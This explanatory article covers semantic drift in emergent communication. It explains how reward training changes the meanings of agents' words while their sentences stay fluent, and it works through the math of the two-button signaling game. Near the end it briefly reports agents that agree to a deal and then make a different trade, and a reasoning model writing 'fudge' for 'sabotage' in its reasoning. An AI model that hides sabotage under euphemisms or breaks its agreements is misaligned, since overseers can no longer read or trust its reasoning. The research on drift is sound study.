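# Semantic drift: when agents' messages stay fluent but their words change meaning

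## How agents come to speak a human language and are then trained on results

Semantic drift is a change in what words mean when artificial agents use a human language among themselves. It can arise when developers teach agents a language from human text and then train them on whether they succeed at a shared task. The agents' sentences may stay grammatical even as the meanings change. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) give an example from a program that learned to caption cartoon scenes in English and was then trained in a guessing game with a second program. It described one picture with the sentence "the tent is in the tree", although the tent stands on the ground. A reader without the picture would imagine a tent in the branches. The researchers took the program to be using "tree" to mean the ground.

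The wider field is called emergent communication, and in its purest form the agents start with no language. They get a set of arbitrary symbols, a task and a reward, and develop a code by trial and error. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an experiment in which the agents' "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 goes with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas. Codes like this take people a lot of work to decipher. When Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained a pair of agents from scratch, the receiving agent picked the right one of two similar pictures 98% of the time, while people who got the same messages were right half the time, no better than guessing. This is a strong reason to start agents off in a human language if people are meant to talk to them, or at least follow what they say to each other.

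### Human text first, then reward

Developers usually train an agent in two stages, as Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. The agent first learns to produce reasonable sentences from a body of human writing. The developers then tune it to raise its score on a task through interaction with a partner.

Agents learn from human writing by predicting the next word. The network takes in the words so far, along with whatever the sentence is about, and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the word the human writer chose more probable. Lazaridou and colleagues trained an agent this way on Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 synthetic pictures with about six human captions each, such as "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire" or "Mike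 is scared of the bear". Their agent turns the picture into a list of numbers and then writes a caption from a vocabulary of 2,685 words. At this point its words mean roughly what they mean in English, because it has learned only from pictures paired with human captions.

Captions alone teach a network to describe a picture, but not to choose the description a listener needs. Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by having people play the guessing game with each other, 50 rounds per condition, with the sender limited to existing captions. When the sender could not see the second picture and picked a true caption at random, the guesser found the right picture in 81% of the difficult rounds. When the sender saw both pictures and could choose a caption that told them apart, the guesser succeeded in 97% of them. All the captions were accurate English in both conditions,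 so the 16-point difference came from choosing a more useful caption.

### One round of the referential game

In the guessing game, called a referential game, a speaker agent knows which of several objects is the target and sends a message about it, and a listener agent has to pick out the target. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, traces the game to David Lewis's 1969 work and lists several variants, including one where the listener can ask for more information and one where it must reconstruct the target instead of choosing it. The version most relevant here uses two pictures, the target and one distractor.

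Suppose Mike sits beside a tent in the target picture and beside a fire in the distractor. (The pictures and numbers are made up, but the procedure is the one Lazaridou and colleagues used.) The speaker sends "mike is sitting on the ground". The listener converts the sentence and each picture into lists of numbers, then computes how well the sentence matches each picture. Since the sentence is true of both pictures, the scores are close, say 1.1 for the tent picture and 1.2 for the fire picture. The listener picks the fire picture because its score is higher, and the speaker receives a reward of −1 for the wrong choice. In a later round with the same pictures, the speaker sends "mike is sitting by the tent". The tent picture scores 2.0 and the fire picture 0.5, so the listener picks the target and the speaker receives a reward of +1.

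What does the speaker's network do with a number like +1? Training of this kind is reinforcement learning: the network tries things, and a reward takes the place of a model answer. The speaker draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so it does not produce the same sentence every time. After the round, a rule named REINFORCE adjusts the weights to lower the quantity

$$L = -\,r \sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, \text{picture}),$$

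where $r$ is the reward and $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the sentence just sent. With $r = +1$, lowering $L$ means making each of those words more probable in similar circumstances. With $r = -1$ it means making them less probable. If the speaker had given "tent" a probability of 0.10 after "by the", it might give it 0.11 next time.

The reward applies to the whole sentence, so it adjusts "mike" in the same way as "tent", although "mike" did nothing to separate the two pictures. It takes many rounds for the credit to settle on the words that tend to go with success. The formula also contains no human caption, and the picture enters it only because the speaker's probabilities depend on it. The reward therefore favors any sentence that leads the listener to the right picture, without any check that there is a tent in the scene.

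The same method works without pictures. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) chained two translation programs together, one from French to English and one from English to German. Each first learned its own language pair from human translations. The researchers then tuned them jointly on the German alone, rewarding the French-to-English program with the log-probability that its partner gave to the correct German sentence. This raised the quality of the final German from 16.3 to 24.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, but the English in the middle got worse. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses a strategy game in which the speaker, called the instructor, issues commands such as "attack with dragon" and the listener, called the executor, moves the units. Both start from 76,045 pairs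 of instructions and actions that human players produced, and the later training uses only whether the side won or lost.

### Whether the listener learns too

Ideally the listener would be a person, but reinforcement learning needs far too many rounds for that, and experiments with live people are hard to repeat exactly. As Lu and colleagues note, researchers therefore generally use a program instead. There are two ways to do this, and the choice between them affects almost everything that can happen to a word's meaning.

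In joint training, the listener learns alongside the speaker. After each round, Lazaridou and colleagues tell the listener which picture was the target, and its weights shift so that the speaker's latest sentence matches that picture better. In the made-up round above, the listener heard "mike is sitting on the ground" and wrongly chose the fire picture. Joint training would make the listener slightly more likely to connect that sentence with the tent picture, even though it is just as true of the fire picture.

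A fixed listener learns from human language beforehand and does not change while the speaker trains. Lazaridou and colleagues trained theirs on human captions, choosing for each target the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions, and then froze its weights. They expected less drift because the speaker would earn reward only for sentences that the listener could already interpret. However, the speaker can also earn reward by exploiting the listener's mistakes, so the protection depends on how well the listener learned the captions.

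### The language-model score

The most obvious way to keep a speaker's English from degrading during reward training is to measure how English-like each message is. A language model, which is a network trained on ordinary text to predict the next word, can do this by assigning a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole message $m$, written $p(m)$. Because this product is tiny, people usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum, $\log p(m)$, is the message's language-model score.

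The calculation below compares the sentence "the tent is on the ground" with a damaged version, "the tent is on the the", using invented but plausible probabilities.

| Next word | Probability given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| tent | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| is | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| on | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| ground | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| *or, in place of "ground":* the | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

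The good sentence has a probability of two in a million and a score of −13.12. The damaged one has a probability of two in a billion and a score of −20.03. Scores closer to zero indicate more ordinary English. The difference of 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, because the model gives the last word a probability a thousand times lower in the damaged sentence. Every word adds a negative number to the score, so long messages tend to score lower than short ones even when both are flawless.

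Real scores can fall much further. Before any reward training, messages from Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning program scored −8.63 on average. When they tuned the program on the game reward with nothing to protect its language, the average dropped to −442, and one message began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way.

Developers put log-probabilities to work in two ways. One is a fluency penalty, which adds the score to the reward during training. Lee and colleagues did this with a weight $\beta$, so that the speaker's reward becomes

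$$R = \text{task reward} + \beta \log p(m).$$

If both sentences in the table led the listener to the right picture and earned +1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the good one would end up with 1 − 1.31 = −0.31 and the damaged one with 1 − 2.00 = −1.00. Succeeding in broken English now pays less than succeeding in good English. (That both totals are negative does no harm, since training works on whether a reward is better or worse than usual, and Lee and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the usual reward for that reason.)

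The other use is reranking, which freezes the sentence-writing network after it has learned from human text. Lazaridou and colleagues draw 20 candidate captions from the frozen network, and a small additional component, trained on the game reward, chooses which one to send. Log-probabilities matter here because a candidate has to be reasonably probable for the frozen network to produce it, and because the choice can also take that probability into account. The network is a captioning model, so its probabilities depend on the picture as well as the preceding words, and a caption's log-probability is written $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$. It comes from the same word-by-word sum as $\log p(m)$, but a sentence can have a high value for one and a low value for the other.

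### Three kinds of drift

Language drift occurs when reward training pulls agents away from the human language they started with. Lazaridou and colleagues divide it into three kinds.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, trained on captions and game reward together, with little weight on the captions, produced "mike is jenny on the the tent". Lee and colleagues call this syntactic drift. It is the kind of drift anyone can spot by reading.

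In semantic drift, an agent's sentences stay well formed, but a word in them changes meaning. For example, an agent might say "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground.

In pragmatic drift, the words keep their ordinary meanings and the sentence is true, but the agents take more from it than a person would. In one round, a speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only have guessed which picture was meant, but the listener that had trained with this speaker chose correctly, so the pair must have given the message some further meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest it may have meant that the hat was yellow, or something about the picture's brightness that no English speaker would connect with hats. The message alone doesn't show which is right.

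The speakers in these early experiments were small recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Lee and colleagues used networks with a single layer of 256 units. The question of drift has returned with today's reasoning models and groups of language-model agents. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine reasoning models' written-out working for drift under reinforcement learning. According to *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), messages between language-model agents come under the same pressure towards private codes.

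## What it means for a word to change its meaning between agents

The sentence "the tent is in the tree" cannot show on its own that a word has changed its meaning, because the speaker may have misread the picture. To show that "tree" now means the ground, researchers need a pattern that holds over many pictures and departs from ordinary English. Checking for this takes three pieces of information. Researchers can get two by running the agents, and the third has to come from people.

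### The speaker's use, the listener's response and the human reading

The speaker's use of a message is the probability that it sends the message when shown a particular object, written $P(m \mid \text{object})$. The listener's response is the probability that it takes a particular action on receiving the message, $P(\text{action} \mid m)$. In the referential game, the action is picking a picture. The human reading is the message's literal meaning, as an ordinary reader of English would understand it.

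Semantic drift is a stable difference between what a word means to the agents and what it means to a human reader, and it develops during reward training. The speaker regularly uses the word for things people would not, the listener regularly acts on this new use, and a person who reads the word expects something else.

Suppose a ball lies on the ground in some pictures and is stuck in a tree in others (the numbers here are invented). Before reward training, the speaker sends "the ball is in the tree" for 50 of every 100 tree pictures and 1 of every 100 ground pictures. Afterwards, it sends the sentence for 5 of every 100 tree pictures and 40 of every 100 ground pictures. Given this sentence and one picture of each kind, the listener now picks the ground picture 92 times in 100, while people pick the tree picture. This is semantic drift because the speaker and the listener have both changed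 how they use the sentence. If the listener still picked the tree picture, the speaker would only be misleading it. If only the listener had changed, the two would be misunderstanding each other.

The sign of drift is that the speaker used a sentence for one kind of picture and now uses it for another. A low value of $P(m \mid \text{object})$ doesn't indicate drift. Even before reward training, the speaker in this example doesn't mention the tree in half the tree pictures, and people also leave out most of what is true of a scene.

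Researchers can observe this directly in a small game. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) gave their agents objects with five properties, each with five possible values, and a made-up language with one word for each of the 25 values. The speaker describes an object in five words, and the listener tries to rebuild it from them. The researchers tested the agents on objects held back from training, measuring the share of the speaker's words that matched the assigned language and the share of properties the listener got right. Both scores started at about 65% and rose after ordinary training on task success, but the listener's score finished higher. The listener was therefore recovering some properties from words that were wrong in the assigned language. Speaker errors cannot explain this, because a listener that gave a wrong word its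 assigned meaning would rebuild the wrong property.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) uses the term positive signaling when a speaker's messages vary with what it observes or is about to do, and positive listening when a listener's behavior changes with the messages it receives. Both agents need checking because either can meet its condition without the other, as when a speaker signals to a partner that ignores it. The two conditions establish that the agents are communicating, but neither depends on how a human would read the messages, so a pair that uses "tree" for the ground meets both.

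### Where the two published definitions part

Lazaridou and colleagues treat semantic drift as a mismatch between a message's literal meaning and its target object. They measure it with $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$, a captioning model's score for the message given the target picture. As a cross-check, they count how many of the message's words also appear in the human captions for that picture. This count assumes that the captions mention everything true of the scene, so a correct detail that no captioner mentioned lowers the speaker's score.

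Under this definition a plain mistake counts as drift. In one of their examples, before any reward training, the captioning program wrote "mike is wearing a hat" about a picture in which the researchers had marked Jenny as wearing the hat. The program had never had a partner or a reward, so its words could not have changed meaning. The sentence still fits the picture badly, and $\log p(m \mid \text{image})$ would penalize it for the same reason as the tent in the tree. The score also covers the whole sentence, so it is hard to trace to a single word. The speaker that produced "the tent is in the tree" averaged −8.79, against −7.72 for the captioning program. Part of that difference could come from captions that are true but unusual, which are useful when the speaker must tell two pictures apart.

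Jacob and colleagues define the change by the listener's behavior. In the simple signaling game they analyze, a listener can press a red or a blue button, and the messages are "push red" and "push blue". They write $E(a \mid m)$ for the probability that the listener takes action $a$ after message $m$. The listener starts out favoring the English meaning, with $E(\text{red} \mid \text{push red})$ above one half. If training lowers that probability below one half, they call the change executor semantic drift.

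With two buttons, one half is a natural boundary because a listener below it presses the wrong button more often than the right one. That reasoning fails with seven buttons. If a listener responded to "push red" by pressing red 40% of the time and each of the six others 10% of the time, it would fall below one half even though it still pressed red far more often than any other button. In their strategy game, where the listener can build many kinds of unit, the researchers drop the boundary. They record how often an instruction to build one unit leads to each of the others, and treat every mismatch as a sign of drift. Some of these mismatches may already have been present when the listener finished learning from human players.

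This definition leaves out the speaker. Jacob and colleagues tested the listener in the strategy game on instructions from a random speaker, so the results do not show what the trained speaker used the instructions for. Under this definition, a fixed listener can never drift, however its speaker uses words.

The two definitions therefore conflict in some cases. If the captioning program confuses Mike with Jenny, that is drift only under the definition based on the picture. If a speaker describes a picture correctly but a retrained listener takes the description to mean something else, that is drift only under the definition based on the listener. A definition that requires both agents to change is stricter than either and takes more data to apply, because researchers have to compare the speaker's use of a word before and after reward training and then test the listener on the same word.

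*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) comes closer to measuring individual words. It compares each word's prototype, roughly the most typical thing the word names, between the trained model and people. The gap widened sharply after reinforcement learning in every condition. In the best condition, the agents' vocabulary still resembled a human one in other ways, such as how varied it was and how the agents adapted their descriptions to the context. Agents can therefore keep these human-like traits while their words change meaning.

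Some researchers use "semantic drift" to mean something else. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, and splits each agent's posts into an early half and a late half. It represents the content of each post as a list of numbers, averages the lists in each half, and calls the distance between the two averages "individual semantic drift". An agent that switched from posting about cooking to posting about chess would score high on this measure without changing the meaning of any word.

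### Meaning as the belief a message produces

Neither published definition explains what a meaning is. Andreas, Dragan and Klein needed a definition for *Translating Neuralese* (2017) because they wanted to translate the messages of agents that had never learned a human language and exchanged lists of numbers. They had no parallel texts to learn from, so they treated a message's meaning as the belief about the speaker's situation that it produces in a listener, and counted two messages as translations of each other when they produce the same belief.

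In symbols, let $s$ be the speaker's situation and $c$ what the listener can see for itself. The belief after message $m$ is

$$\beta(m, c) = p(s \mid m, c) = \frac{p(m \mid s)\, p(s, c)}{\sum_{s'} p(m \mid s')\, p(s', c)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. It uses how often the speaker sends the message in each situation to calculate how likely each situation is once the message has arrived.

Suppose the ball is on the ground in 80% of the pictures and in the tree in 20%. Before reward training, the speaker sends "the ball is in the tree" for half the tree pictures and 1% of the ground pictures. A listener who knows these rates should believe the ball is in the tree with probability $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.008)$, or 93%. After reward training, the speaker sends the sentence for 5% of the tree pictures and 40% of the ground pictures. The probability drops to $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.32)$, or 3%, so the same sentence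 now supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

Andreas and colleagues measure the distance between two such beliefs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_s \beta(s) \log \frac{\beta(s)}{\beta'(s)},$$

averaged over the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. It is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they separate. For the drifted belief measured against the original one, it comes to about 2.4. They built the measure to choose between possible translations, but it works equally well for one English sentence as two groups of speakers use it.

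They also prove a bound for a simplified game with a single message, rewards between 0 and 1, and a listener that takes the best action given its belief. In this game, a translation with divergence at most $D$ lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. If $D$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1, so a translation that closely matches beliefs also keeps the reward close. If $D$ is 2.4, the bound is above 1, the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

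Matching behavior doesn't guarantee matching beliefs, as Andreas and colleagues show with an example about shapes. One language has a separate word for every shape, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked large or small to match the size of the shape, which is a large hexagon. "Many" is the closest in meaning to "hexagon", but in this game only "few" is certain to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator who cared only about the action would choose "few" and leave the listener with a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose the belief account of meaning because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. Someone reading agents' messages has the same reason to prefer it, since a partner's successful action is weak evidence that the words were accurate.

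The account has limits as a definition of drift. It assumes that both players use language in the same way and that the listener applies Bayes' rule, so it gives the belief that a listener should form from the speaker's habits. An actual listener may respond differently, which only a test of $P(\text{action} \mid m)$ will reveal. The account also treats every regularity as part of the meaning. If someone mostly says "lovely weather" at weekends, hearing the phrase is evidence that it is the weekend, but nobody would say that the phrase means "weekend". The literal meaning has to come from something other than these statistics.

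Estimating the beliefs is also difficult outside small games. Andreas and colleagues tested their translations in a driving game where two cars that cannot see each other must cross without colliding. They built a simulated human reader that agreed with real people's judgments 77% of the time, and used it to identify which of two situations a message came from. It was right for 77% of human messages and 57% of translated agent messages, compared with 50% for guessing.

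### Hard cases

The table lists cases near the boundary and answers three questions about each. A partner decodes a message if it works out what the speaker was actually using the message for.

| Case | Is the use consistent? | Does the partner decode it? | Is it literally true? | Semantic drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A captioning program writes that Mike wears the hat when Jenny does | No | No | No | No, a mistake |
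| A lie: "the key is in the drawer", said by someone who has it in a pocket | No | No, the partner believes the sentence | No | No |
| One word swapped for another: "punk" for "child" | Often | Yes | No | Yes |
| A word made broader: "dog" for any animal | Yes | Yes | Only of dogs | Yes |
| A word made narrower: "hat" for yellow hats only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| A change in the listener only: "build swordmen" leads to spearmen | The speaker's use is unknown | Unknown | An order is neither true nor false | Disputable |
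| "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures | Unknown from one round | Yes | Yes | Disputable |
| A technical term: "mouse" for a pointing device | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the published sense | No |

The mistake is harder to classify when a program makes it consistently. A program that can't tell the two children apart may call Jenny "Mike" in every picture, and a partner that trains alongside it may learn to compensate. The pair would then have a new use for "Mike", even though it began as an error.

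A lie works only if words keep their meaning, because the partner is deceived by taking "in the drawer" in the ordinary way. The nearest case among trained agents, which Lu and colleagues list as "functional drift", is an agent that agrees to a deal and then makes a different trade. As long as the partner takes the agreement at face value, this is a broken promise, whether or not the program can be said to intend deception. If both agents came to treat "agreed" as an empty phrase, the word's meaning would have changed.

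A swapped word is the clearest kind of drift, but establishing it still takes repeated examples. Lee and colleagues found that one of their speakers wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 sentences where a human translator had "child". The evidence from Lazaridou and colleagues is weaker. They report only that the speaker behind the tent sentence "occasionally shifts the semantics of words". That sentence illustrates drift, but a single example cannot show how consistently the speaker used "tree" for the ground.

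It is harder to judge whether a word has drifted when its meaning has only become broader or narrower. If agents call every animal a dog, a reader will eventually notice a false sentence. If they use "hat" only for yellow hats, everything they say about hats is true, but the reader doesn't learn that the hats are yellow. This is still drift by the definition used here, because the agents consistently use and understand the word in a sense that differs from the English one, though it would not be drift under a definition that requires a false sentence.

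The swordmen example comes from Jacob and colleagues' strategy game. They found that some words changed meaning more than others, "swordman" most of all. They suggest that this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so a listener that misreads the order as one for spearmen tends to do better. It is unknown whether the speaker also came to send "build swordmen" when it needed spearmen, because the test used a random speaker. If it did, the agents fully swapped the meanings. Otherwise, the two agents no longer agree on the word, and "executor semantic drift" is the accurate name.

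Lazaridou and colleagues count "Mike has a hat" as pragmatic drift, but under the belief account there is no reason to separate it from semantic drift, since the listener learns something from the message that an English speaker would not. More rounds could help settle which it is. If the speaker consistently avoided the word "hat" for red hats, the word's meaning had narrowed. If it freely used the word for red hats, and the extra information came only from its choice of this sentence for this pair of pictures, "pragmatic" is the right label. The researchers compare the case to a "conceptual pact", psychologists' term for an agreement between two people on how to refer to something.

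Current models may not form such pacts just by talking. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs of people and pairs of language-model agents playing reference games. It also compared these real pairs with artificial ones made by combining players from separate conversations. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared core of words were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. The agents' wording overlapped whether or not they had played together, which the study attributes to shared pretraining and wordy descriptions. This finding doesn't extend to the agents that produced "Mike has a hat", whose weights changed after each round of play.

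A technical term departs from everyday usage as much as a swapped word does. A person who doesn't know that "mouse" can mean a pointing device will misread "the mouse is on the desk". But the person can look the word up, so the published definition becomes part of its literal meaning. Agreement between agents doesn't make a new meaning literal in this way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes that agents test each other on shared events, keep only the terms on which their disagreement stays within a set bound, and repeat the test later to catch drift. This can show that the agents agree with each other, but two agents that both applied "urgent" to the least important messages would pass, and a person reading the word would still misunderstand it.

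The same work cites a finding by Schoen and colleagues that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, consistently used words such as "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. There was no separate listener, because o3 itself read what it had written. "Fudge" can already mean adjusting something dishonestly, so a reader could call this a euphemism instead of a new meaning.

### How words change among people

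Words in human languages change meaning all the time. Jacob and colleagues note that historical linguists use "semantic drift" for a range of such changes, including specific words becoming general, general words becoming specific, and names of parts coming to stand for the whole. According to Brandizzi's review, speakers adapt to each other's conventions in both human and machine communication.

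In Smith's simulation in *Stable communication through dynamic language*, an adult in each generation talks to a child about objects in view, and the child never learns which object the adult meant. The child counts which meanings could fit each word in each scene, settles on the most likely one, and then becomes the adult who teaches a new child. The language changed quickly over the generations, partly because children sometimes attached a word to a broader category than their teacher had, but adult and child could still communicate within each generation. Smith counted a conversation as successful when both settled on the same object, even if they had different categories in mind. Task success in a referential game is judged the same way, so it can stay high while word meanings change.

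Real languages change more slowly than Smith's. Jacob and colleagues cite research suggesting that the meanings of human words are stable compared with the tasks people use them for, and that words are less likely to disappear when a language has many speakers and when people use them often. Two agents training together on one game have neither protection. Changes in human language also leave a record. "Awful" once meant awe-inspiring, and anyone puzzled by the word in an old sermon can learn this from a dictionary or from other texts of the time. For a pair of agents, the only comparable record is a log of their messages and what each one referred to, if somebody kept one.

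Larger groups of agents do not necessarily behave like a human community. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) argues that words can stay in use among AI agents without their meanings settling. Part of its evidence compares 17 words on Moltbook and on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion site for people. The comparison tracks the other words that each one tends to appear near, not the objects it refers to. It is also small, with three to six words in each group, and it covers weeks of posts on Moltbook but years on PTT.

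## How shared reward moves a word to a new meaning

The two-button game that Jacob and colleagues analyze is simple enough to calculate how a word's meaning changes from start to finish. In each round the speaker sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the message and presses the red or the blue button. Both agents earn 1 if the listener presses red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise. For a given shape and button, the reward is the same whichever message the speaker sent.

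A pair that uses the messages with their English meanings can win every round. So can a pair that swaps the meanings, with the speaker sending "push blue" for a triangle and the listener responding by pressing red. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) uses David Lewis's term "signaling system" for any arrangement that works. It also describes Brian Skyrms's view that meaning arises when agents settle on one of several possible systems. Agents that learned English first have already settled on one, but reward training can still move them to the swapped one.

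Jacob and colleagues describe each agent by a single number. For the speaker, $\theta_I$ is the probability of sending the message that is correct in English, which is "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. For the listener, $\theta_E$ is the probability of pressing the button that the message names. Both numbers are 1 in perfect English and 0 in the swapped system.

A round can succeed in two ways. Either the speaker sends the correct message and the listener obeys it, or the speaker sends the wrong message and the listener presses the wrong button for it, so that the two errors cancel. The probability of success is therefore

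$$J = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

Replacing $\theta_I$ with $1-\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ with $1-\theta_E$ swaps the two terms and leaves $J$ unchanged. English and its mirror image therefore get the same reward, and only the agents' starting values favor English.

### How the speaker and listener pull on each other

Training moves each number in the direction that raises $J$, and it moves faster where $J$ is steeper. Jacob and colleagues study what happens as the training steps become infinitely small, which mathematicians call a gradient flow. They obtain

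$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \frac12, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \frac12.$$

The slopes of the $J$ above, $2\theta_E - 1$ and $2\theta_I - 1$, are twice as large as Jacob and colleagues' because their expected reward has an extra factor of ½. The factor seems to be a slip, since it would limit the reward to ½, whereas they state that perfect play earns 1. Without it, training follows the same path twice as fast.

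Each agent's rate of change depends only on the other agent. The speaker's use becomes more English when the listener mostly follows the English meaning ($\theta_E$ above ½), and the listener's reading becomes less English when the speaker mostly sends the wrong message ($\theta_I$ below ½). When one agent is above ½ and the other below, the one farther from ½ pulls the other to its side.

The equations become easy to solve after adding and subtracting them. The sum $s = \theta_I + \theta_E - 1$ satisfies $ds/dt = s$, so it grows as $e^t$ and keeps its sign. The difference $\theta_I - \theta_E$ shrinks as $e^{-t}$. Over time the two agents become more alike, and together they move away from one half. If $s$ is positive at the start, both numbers end at 1. If it is negative, both end at 0. Jacob and colleagues' first proposition follows: the pair drifts when

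$$\theta_I(0) + \theta_E(0) < 1.$$

They also check that this result holds when the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Once one reaches 0 or 1, the other moves steadily to the same value.

Suppose the speaker starts at 0.3 and the listener at 0.6. The listener reads the messages correctly more often than not, but the two values sum to only 0.9, so the pair should drift. The equations give these values over time.

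| Time | Speaker, $\theta_I$ | Listener, $\theta_E$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At first the speaker moves toward English, because the listener still favors it. But the speaker starts 0.2 below one half and the listener only 0.1 above it, so the listener changes twice as fast. At about $t = 0.55$ the listener's reading falls below one half, and from then on the agents push each other towards the swapped system. Success rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the success rate would see steady progress.

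Comparing each agent's best response to the other also shows why the listener is the one to change. If the speaker kept its habits, the listener would do best by reversing the English meaning of every message, which would succeed in 70% of rounds. If the listener kept its habits, the speaker would do best by always using correct English, which would succeed in 60%. The first figure is higher exactly when $\theta_E + \theta_I < 1$, which is equivalent to the drift condition $1-\theta_I > \theta_E$.

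With a fixed listener, $\theta_E$ would stay at 0.6 and the speaker's value would climb to 1. The pair would keep the English meanings but win at most 60% of rounds, when they could win every round by abandoning English. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a fixed listener largely prevents drift because it anchors the messages to the text the listener learned from.

*Emergent Communication*, a 2022 paper on games of this family, describes the same mutual adaptation more generally by splitting the training loss into two terms. The first is high when the speaker's messages are ambiguous because one message goes with several objects. The second, the co-adaptation term, measures the gap between the listener and the best possible listener for that speaker, whose beliefs match what the speaker's habits imply under Bayes' rule. The listener learns only from the co-adaptation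 term, so it learns only to catch up with the way the speaker currently uses the messages. The speaker learns from both terms, and the co-adaptation term pushes it towards messages the listener can already interpret. Neither term includes what a message means to a person.

Under the two-button proposition, agents that both start above one half never drift, because the sum is above 1. Drift in this game therefore begins with a speaker that already uses the words wrongly more than half the time. A quarter of the starting points with a listener above one half lead to drift, but developers don't choose starting points at random. A speaker trained on human text should start well above one half for common words. It is more likely to start below one half for words that were rare in the text, or for things it cannot tell apart.

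The game also leaves out much of what real agents do. Each agent has a single number, and different messages always trigger different behavior unless that number is exactly one half, so a listener cannot learn to ignore the messages. Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents and larger sets of messages to future work. The smooth path is an idealization too. Actual training uses a limited sample of rounds, so a pair that starts close to the line could cross it by chance.

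### One listener with two opposed speakers

To counter this drift, Jacob and colleagues train one listener with several speakers that have different goals. In the two-button version, a second speaker plays with the rewards reversed, so a triangle calls for the blue button and a square for the red one. As before, $\theta_{I2}$ is the probability that this speaker sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. If it uses English perfectly, $\theta_{I2} = 0$, because it sends "push blue" for a triangle and "push red" for a square.

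The gradient flow for the three agents is

$$\frac{d\theta_{I1}}{dt} = \frac12\left(\theta_E - \frac12\right), \quad \frac{d\theta_{I2}}{dt} = -\frac12\left(\theta_E - \frac12\right), \quad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \frac12\left(\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}\right).$$

Differentiating the listener's equation once more and substituting the speakers' equations gives

$$\frac{d^2\theta_E}{dt^2} = \frac12\left(\theta_E - \frac12\right).$$

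Jacob and colleagues assume that the two speakers start with the same number. The listener's initial rate of change is then zero, and the solution is

$$\theta_E(t) = \frac12 + \left(\theta_E(0) - \frac12\right)\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 at zero and then grows without limit. The listener's number therefore moves away from one half in whichever direction it started. The formula does not depend on the speakers' starting number. It holds until one of the three numbers reaches 0 or 1, and Jacob and colleagues show that a listener's number above one half keeps rising after that. Their second proposition is that, with equal speakers, a listener that starts out favoring English never drifts.

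Suppose the listener again starts at 0.6 and both speakers start at 0.3, the value that led to drift when there was one speaker. The first speaker sends the wrong message 70% of the time. The second has the same habit but the opposite goal, so it sends the right message 70% of the time. Their effects on the listener cancel exactly. The listener's slight preference for English pulls the first speaker's value up and the second's down, so both become more English. The listener then follows them, and all three end up speaking perfect English and succeeding in every round of both games.

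If all three agents in the second game swapped the two messages, they would still win every round, so the reward doesn't depend on the words there either. The second game does change which starting points lead training to the swapped system.

That makes the assumption of equal speakers important. Jacob and colleagues do not work out what happens without it, but their equations also have a solution for unequal speakers. The calculation below is an extension of theirs and does not appear in their paper:

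$$\theta_E(t) = \frac12 + \left(\theta_E(0) - \frac12\right)\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{\theta_{I1}(0) - \theta_{I2}(0)}{\sqrt2}\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

As $t$ grows, cosh and sinh (the hyperbolic sine) become almost equal, so the sign of their combined coefficient decides the outcome. The listener drifts when

$$\left(\theta_E(0) - \frac12\right) + \frac{\theta_{I1}(0) - \theta_{I2}(0)}{\sqrt2} < 0.$$

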